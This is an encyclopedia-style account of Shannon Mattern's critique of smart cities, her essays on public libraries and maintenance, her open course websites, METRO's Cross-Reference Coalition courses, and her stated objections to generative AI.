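Places Journal and Princeton University Press publish a series of short books in which long-standing contributors rework their essays. Mattern's *A City Is Not a Computer* (2021) was the second. She told The Overhead Wire that the editors had proposed the book, and that she chose the pieces on smart cities partly because they had reached the most readers. By then she had "pretty much had it with 'smartness'", as Bert (2021) quotes her in a favourable review for the American Society of Civil Engineers.

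The four main chapters rework her essays on dashboards, the computer metaphor, public libraries and maintenance. She also added material on the pandemic and the protests of 2020. Koehler's 2022 review, also titled *A City Is Not a Computer*, counts the introduction and conclusion as new chapters, while A Daily Dose of Architecture Books' *A City Is Not a Computer* (2021) treats the conclusion as another reworked essay. Both views are partly right, because the conclusion returns to Hudson Yards, the Manhattan development she had written about in 2016, but uses it to complete an argument about trees that starts in the new introduction.

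That argument begins with the architect Christopher Alexander, who wrote in 1965 that "a city is not a tree". He meant a tree diagram, in which every part belongs to only one larger part, as when a planner assigns each street to one neighbourhood and each neighbourhood to one district. In real cities the parts overlap, forming what Alexander called a semilattice. Mattern's title echoes his by accident. Someone pointed out the resemblance to her after the essay appeared, and she uses the connection in the book because computers often store data in tree structures too.

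She then replaces the diagram with a living tree. Grafting joins a cutting from one plant to the roots of another, and the two grow together. Mattern thinks cities have always developed like this, with new systems joined to old ones. She looks for the same thing in her deep maps. Hannah R. Hopkins, reviewing the book for the journal *Information & Culture*, quotes her hope for an urban rootstock that puts "environmental, racial, and digital justice over efficiency".

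The chapter on maintenance is more practical. It moves down in scale from roads and bridges to buildings, household objects and finally data, which people also have to clean and repair. According to Spacing, much of the knowledge involved is hidden from those who benefit from it. Mattern told The Overhead Wire that people often learn repair by watching an expert deal with a messy situation, which a manual or an app cannot replace. A city also cannot maintain each layer separately. A modern transit system needs tracks in good condition, working software and clean data, each looked after by people in different professions. These workers' health and safety are part of the upkeep. Galvan, writing for a library journal in *Book Reviews*, valued the chapter for making this work easier to see.

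### Can the book guide a planner?

Most reviewers liked the book. The philosopher of technology Evan Selinger, in a comment that Princeton University Press reproduces, praised its account of "types of intelligence that technocratic visions of smart cities unduly diminish". Technology ethicists generally use Mattern's work in much the same way, as a reminder of what a system has left out.

Koehler, an architect, had more doubts. He pointed out that a computer can store and process any kind of information, so Mattern's criticism applies only to one idea of the computer, as a machine for improving performance. He is right. Alexander's semilattice is a mathematical structure, and a computer can store one as easily as a tree. Google's search engine works on a web of links in which any page can link to any other. If a smart city forces people into rigid categories, it does so because its designers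 chose those categories.

Koehler also turns the grafting image against Mattern. Google Home, an app that controls heating and lighting, had passed 100 million downloads and worked in existing buildings without a master plan or control room, so he asks why it doesn't count as a graft. His evidence that such products measurably reduced cities' carbon emissions is weak, since it is Google Nest's own claim. But his question is fair, and the image of grafting can't answer it, because a gardener can graft a bad branch as well as a good one. Mattern would presumably object to Google's control over the data, but that objection comes from her views on justice and public ownership and doesn't depend on the grafting image.

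A planner who can fund either traffic sensors or a repair crew would have a similar difficulty. In Metropolis' *A New Book by Shannon Mattern Reveals the Consequences of 'Smart Cities'*, Mattern says that the book is about "a multiplication of metaphors", and that a city is a tree, a graft and a computer at once. Several metaphors may help the planner notice more of what is at stake, but they don't help her decide what to do when sensor data conflicts with what residents say. The maintenance chapter is more useful here, because a city can at least find out what it has neglected and budget for the repairs.

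Ben Green's *The Smart Enough City* offers a simpler test, which is whether a technology is adopted for civic reasons or just to have the most advanced tools. Green applies it to the car, the most recent of Doctoroff's revolutions. He argues that cars need not have harmed cities, but that the belief that they were the key to urban progress was disastrous.

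## Libraries, teaching and collaboration

Near the end of the library chapter in *A City Is Not a Computer*, Mattern asks readers to imagine universities, libraries, broadcasters, the post office and telecommunications networks working together as one system of public knowledge. Libraries are the part of that system she has studied longest. Early in her career, she had to explain to other media scholars why libraries belonged in their field. "They are buildings full of books and media," she said in a podcast interview in late 2021. When she was starting out, theorists were writing much about archives and very little about public libraries, although she thought libraries did equally radical work with very little money.

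### The stretched library

*Library as Infrastructure* (Places Journal, 2014) opens with Melvil Dewey, who devised the decimal classification and ran a company that sold library furniture and filing equipment. Dewey understood that a classification scheme, a cabinet and a trained librarian work best when they serve the same purpose. In 2019, Mattern added a note about his anti-Semitism and sexism, after the American Library Association decided to remove his name from an award. Mattern describes the library as several infrastructures: architectural, technological, social, ethical and epistemological (how it defines and promotes knowledge). These can support one another or conflict. For example, a library that keeps pursuing the newest devices may neglect people who need help with a benefits form.

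Mattern preferred this description to the fashionable idea of the library as a "platform". David Weinberger had proposed in 2012 that libraries open their collections and data for anyone to build on. Mattern objected that a platform is a flat stage, and nobody thinks to look underneath it. San Antonio had just opened a library without printed books, which offered 10,000 e-books through a 3M app. A reader there could not easily tell where the books were stored, who had negotiated the licences, or why the software suggested one title over another.

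Mattern admired how much libraries managed to do. The Queens library employed case managers who helped people find out which public benefits they could claim. Fayetteville, New York, with 4,373 residents, was thought to have the first public library with a makerspace, a workshop with tools such as 3D printers. She was less sure about makerspaces, and asked what knowledge anyone produces by printing a keychain.

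Mattern worried more about the total number of services libraries were expected to provide. Ruth Faklis, who directed a library district in suburban Chicago, listed what people had asked of her libraries, including warming stations, polling places and childcare during teachers' strikes. The requests usually came without funding, and any funding fell short of the cost. Mattern asked whether architects should keep designing for an ever longer list of services, or whether libraries had reached their limit. She told Urban Omnibus the same year that relying on libraries to fill the gaps left by other services was "unfair and dangerous".

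Mattern found the best relief for crowded libraries in Seattle, where the Ballard branch shares a building with a small city office. Residents can pay utility bills and apply for passports at the office, so librarians send them next door and have more time for reference questions and story hours. The arrangement depends on the city paying for both, because librarians cannot refer anyone to a service that has closed. Closures and cuts elsewhere are a large part of why libraries became so crowded.

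### Readers whom libraries excluded

Some people have responded to the shortcomings of public libraries by starting their own. In an early essay, *Marginalia* (Places Journal), Mattern surveyed the small collections that volunteers and artists were setting up in phone booths, parks and wooden boxes on street corners. Most of the librarians she interviewed liked them, but some worried that politicians would see a box of free books and conclude that a city could manage without professional staff. Mattern took this worry seriously because few of her students seemed aware of the work behind the databases they used every day.

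*Fugitive Libraries* (Places Journal, 2019) discusses collections that grew out of exclusion from public libraries. Mattern had attended many conferences where someone praised the public library as one of the last truly democratic spaces and someone else, often a person of color, replied that not everybody felt welcome there. History supports the objection. Birmingham, Alabama, at first admitted Black readers to its main library, then barred them as soon as they had raised money for a library in a high school. When the city opened a Black branch in 1918, it kept the branch's books separate so that Black and white readers would never handle the same copy. In the 1960s, a few Southern cities integrated their libraries but removed all the tables and chairs.

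Black readers have founded their own libraries since the early nineteenth century, and Mattern interviewed people who still do. OlaRonke Akinmowo started the Free Black Women's Library on a Brooklyn stoop in 2015. By 2019 she had more than 1,300 books by Black women, which she took to a different part of the city each month. She used no public money, so she could hold frank discussions about police brutality or domestic violence without answering to a funder. She also hauled the boxes herself, and told Mattern that she wanted the project to feel more legitimate, like "a real library".

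Alexis Pauline Gumbs and her partner Sangodare kept a Black feminist library in their living room in Durham, North Carolina. Many donors had unstable housing and could use the books they had given only if they could get to Durham. The couple planned a bookmobile and hoped to buy land for a permanent archive.

Both projects gave up the stability of a city branch library for more independence. Mattern advises public libraries against adopting them, because official attention can expose people who had good reasons to stay out of sight, and some of the founders do not want to join. The artist Kameelah Janan Rasheed, who collects photographs and other traces of Black family life, told Mattern that she meant to build an institution of her own.

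### Lending networks and a library newsroom

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the dismantling of the Institute of Museum and Library Services, the federal agency that supports state libraries and, through them, interlibrary loan. Mattern defended public libraries in response. *Extralibrary Loan* (Places Journal, 2025) explains that libraries borrow from one another because none can own everything, and that small rural libraries gain the most. Sharing also saves money. An Arkansas library director whom Mattern cites said that the state paid about $800,000 for a research database that would cost some $47 million if every library bought it separately.

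Mattern reported that interlibrary loan had shut down across Florida, and a local newspaper she cites said the service ended in three counties there because of lost federal funding. Her other example, the break-up of a lending network in northern Idaho, is weaker because, according to the headline of the article she cites, it resulted from moves by one of the member libraries.

Mattern uses "extralibrary loan" to mean what people lend to the library, such as their time, skills, taxes and presence at board meetings. Her main example is the Library Newsroom at the Sunset Park branch of the Brooklyn Public Library, whose meetings she attended in the spring of 2025. Twice a month, a group that included a romance editor, tech workers, retirees and high school students met over Chinese food to decide what they wanted to know about the neighbourhood and how to find out. More than twenty people came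 to some meetings.

They published a newspaper, the *Sunset Park Sun*, with a welcome message in English, Spanish and Chinese. The first issue had guides to ranked-choice voting and the new composting rules, and an investigation into renovations at the recreation centre with a list of the writer's sources. The journalist Terry Parris, Jr., one of the organisers, had worked on a series of open newsroom meetings in Brooklyn libraries in 2019. He called the paper a "social project" as well.

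Mattern connects the newsroom to the collapse of local news. In 2025, 213 American counties had no professional news outlet and another 1,524 had only one. Brooklyn has many experienced journalists who can help, but those counties presumably have few. Money is also a problem. In Albany, a pilot financed by Google produced eight articles with the local daily and then stopped, and an editor there said it felt unfinished. The Brooklyn organisers concluded that a newsroom needs paid staff. Mattern shows that residents will turn up and do careful reporting, but she offers no evidence on how many neighbours read it or what they learned.

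Many library workers want a narrower mission. Mattern quotes Kelly Jensen, who writes about libraries for the website Book Riot and insists that they are places of information, "not safety nets for broken systems elsewhere". Jensen rules out cooling centres and mental health clinics. Brooklyn staff told Mattern that they get extra work because people come to the library after trying everywhere else. City agencies hand out flyers with only a QR code, and the online forms may then reject a public computer or send a security code to a phone the applicant does not own.

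Mattern replies that newsrooms and media studios serve the library's central purpose in a new form. She thinks libraries have become more useful at each step from the private collection to the reading room, the lending card and interlibrary loan, and that they should now extend their reach again. This position is bolder than the one she took in 2014.

Mattern and Jensen need not disagree about the newsroom, because a neighbourhood newspaper is about information by anyone's definition. The community kitchens and tool exchanges that Mattern would also like to place alongside libraries are harder cases. Librarians could end up with less to do if those partners bring their own staff and budgets, as the city office does at Ballard. Otherwise, Jensen is right, and the same exhausted librarians will have to run the kitchens too.

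### Courses and their websites

Mattern has designed and taught more than 40 courses and advised over 70 theses and dissertations, according to METRO's biography. She won The New School's Distinguished University Teaching Award, and Penn nominated her for its Lindback teaching award in her second year there. She has put nearly all her courses on open websites since 2002, according to METRO, or since 2004, according to Mattern herself. She also publishes her students' projects there with their permission.

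Her research and teaching often overlap. She credited students in two New School classes, on archives, libraries and databases, with ideas for the 2014 library essay. At Penn, her spring 2024 class on local media produced a field guide to Philadelphia, for which two students studied barbers and nail technicians as people who pass on neighbourhood news. *Extralibrary Loan* includes the same idea and credits both students. In the podcast interview, she said that classes built around a group project take a lot of managing in addition to the teaching.

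The website for "The Misfit", a course Mattern taught in autumn 2025, is a good example of her method. METRO's introduction begins with the theme and a list of goals, then describes the publication the class will make together and the organisations the participants come from. The schedule is unusually wordy because Mattern explains under each reading why she chose it, what to concentrate on and which questions to keep in mind. She mixes formats and lengths so that nobody has to read four dense academic articles in one week, and sometimes assigns a review or an interview with the author instead of the whole book. She suggests listening to the podcasts on a walk or in a rowing boat.

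She plans the whole term in advance and promises that any later change will leave the workload the same or reduce it. She also tells participants that they don't have to do the reading, since "nobody's tracking you", but encourages them to do it because the guests who have agreed to come each week deserve an informed audience. This probably works better with adults who applied to be there than it would in a compulsory course. People outside the class can also use the commentary to see why one text follows another, which they couldn't learn from an ordinary reading list.

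### Collaborators

Mattern and her Parsons colleagues built the Urban Research Toolkit (2010–14), a platform for her deep-mapping students. In 2014 she also helped organise a study of New York's branch libraries by the Architectural League of New York and the Center for an Urban Future, a policy research group. Teams of designers worked on new layouts, services and ways of paying for them. To accompany the study, Mattern interviewed Nate Hill for Urban Omnibus. Hill was then deputy director of the public library in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where he had turned a junk-filled floor of 12,000 square feet into a public workshop. He said that in his earlier library jobs he had looked for spare closets where he could try things out. Mattern replied that New York's branches were similarly short of space, and that the designers would have to make room through small changes. Hill has been executive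 director of METRO, Mattern's employer, since 2015.

Some of her other library projects were for the public. The New School's *Faculty Member Shannon Mattern Has Work Published in "TOMORROWS"* announced a curatorial fellowship, "The Library's Other Intelligences", for her and Jussi Parikka to carry out with the Helsinki Central Library. She has described exhibitions with libraries as among her most fruitful collaborations. For Urban Omnibus, she wrote about the hidden delivery and storage systems of New York's libraries. She also interviewed Ben Vershbow, the former director of the New York Public Library's digital laboratory, for Urban Omnibus about preserving a city's memory.

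### METRO and the Cross-Reference Coalition

Mattern spent about a decade on METRO's board, part of it as president. In 2021, she described the work as finding ways for several hundred libraries to share their efforts instead of each providing the same service. She then joined the staff as METRO's first Director of Creative Research, and wrote in *Extralibrary Loan* that she had resigned her professorship to take the role.

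Her main project there is the Cross-Reference Coalition, which METRO calls "an experimental public school". It brings library and archive workers together with graduate students, artists and designers, and holds many of its classes at institutions around the city. The name comes from the library catalogue, where a cross-reference sends the reader from one heading to a related one. Mattern hopes that people from different institutions will find common interests and then work together.

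In *Join Us For Misfits* (2025), METRO's Becca Quon invited applications for the first course, "The Misfit". The free, graduate-level course ran for ten weeks and covered objects that don't fit on shelves, people and things that defy classification, and institutions that deliberately ignore professional standards. Its 17 participants came from places as different as Poets House, the Queens Public Library and the city's Department of Transportation.

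"Search & Discovery" followed in February 2026, with a standard fee of $125. Each week covered a different way of finding things, and the class was to finish by making a scavenger hunt, map or field guide to the city's collections. METRO scheduled the third course, "Public Study", for 23 September to 9 December 2026. Its subject is the history and future of alternative schools, and a joint project is to follow by June.

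According to METRO's *About the Fall 2026 Course*, the class takes up to 15 people, and those on low incomes pay $50. METRO cannot award degrees or university credit, but Mattern offers to help graduate students arrange an independent study at their own universities, drawing on her long experience of what she calls "bespoke bureaucratic work-arounds". Sessions start at 3.30 pm so that the class can visit institutions while they are open. People with ordinary jobs therefore need their employers' permission, which earlier participants got.

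The Coalition is tiny compared with the universities whose failings prompted it. It also mainly reaches artists and people who already work or study in cultural institutions. The open websites and publications could extend its reach if other people use them to start their own classes.

### Automation and generative AI

Mattern's opposition to generative AI recurs in these courses. The description of "The Misfit" promised to push back against "automation's flattening fakery", and in her essay on the Coalition's purpose she calls the present an age of "industrialized, automated ignorance". Quon's *Announcing 'Search & Discovery'* (2025) blames search engine optimisation and generative AI for having "progressively destroyed web search" but, as a course advertisement, gives no evidence for this. The course explored other ways of finding things out, with plans to invite navigators, tour guides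 and archaeologists.

Mattern explains her objections to AI in *Extralibrary Loan*. She writes that AI companies disregard the skills of people who make culture and the rights of creators and their subjects, that their crawlers overwhelm online archives, and that their systems harm the environment and produce falsehoods. She also objects to the beliefs of some of the founders. She has opted out of using AI herself, and wants libraries to reject the claim that it is inevitable and to keep "principled refusal" open to staff and patrons. More accurate models would weaken her complaint about falsehoods, but not her complaints about overloaded archives and creators' rights.

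Refusing AI is harder for a library than for a writer, because some patrons have no computer at home and a library that refused AI altogether would be making the choice for them too. Mattern stops short of recommending complete refusal. She mentions libraries that teach about AI, including Queens, which ran a five-week course with New York University, and she thinks a public library is the best place for people of all ages to argue about it. In a note, she quotes at length from the artist Eryk Salvaggio, who warns that movements that simply abandon the technology leave its development and regulation to industry. She does not discuss AI alignment or catastrophic risk in these essays and course descriptions.

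In February 2026 Mattern gave a talk at Swarthmore College called "Friends, Neighbors, and Artificial Agents", about the design of campus libraries. The college's announcement contains little about artificial agents and mostly covers the idea of neighbours, which comes from the art historian Aby Warburg. He shelved each of his books beside others that might contradict it or suggest a new line of thought.
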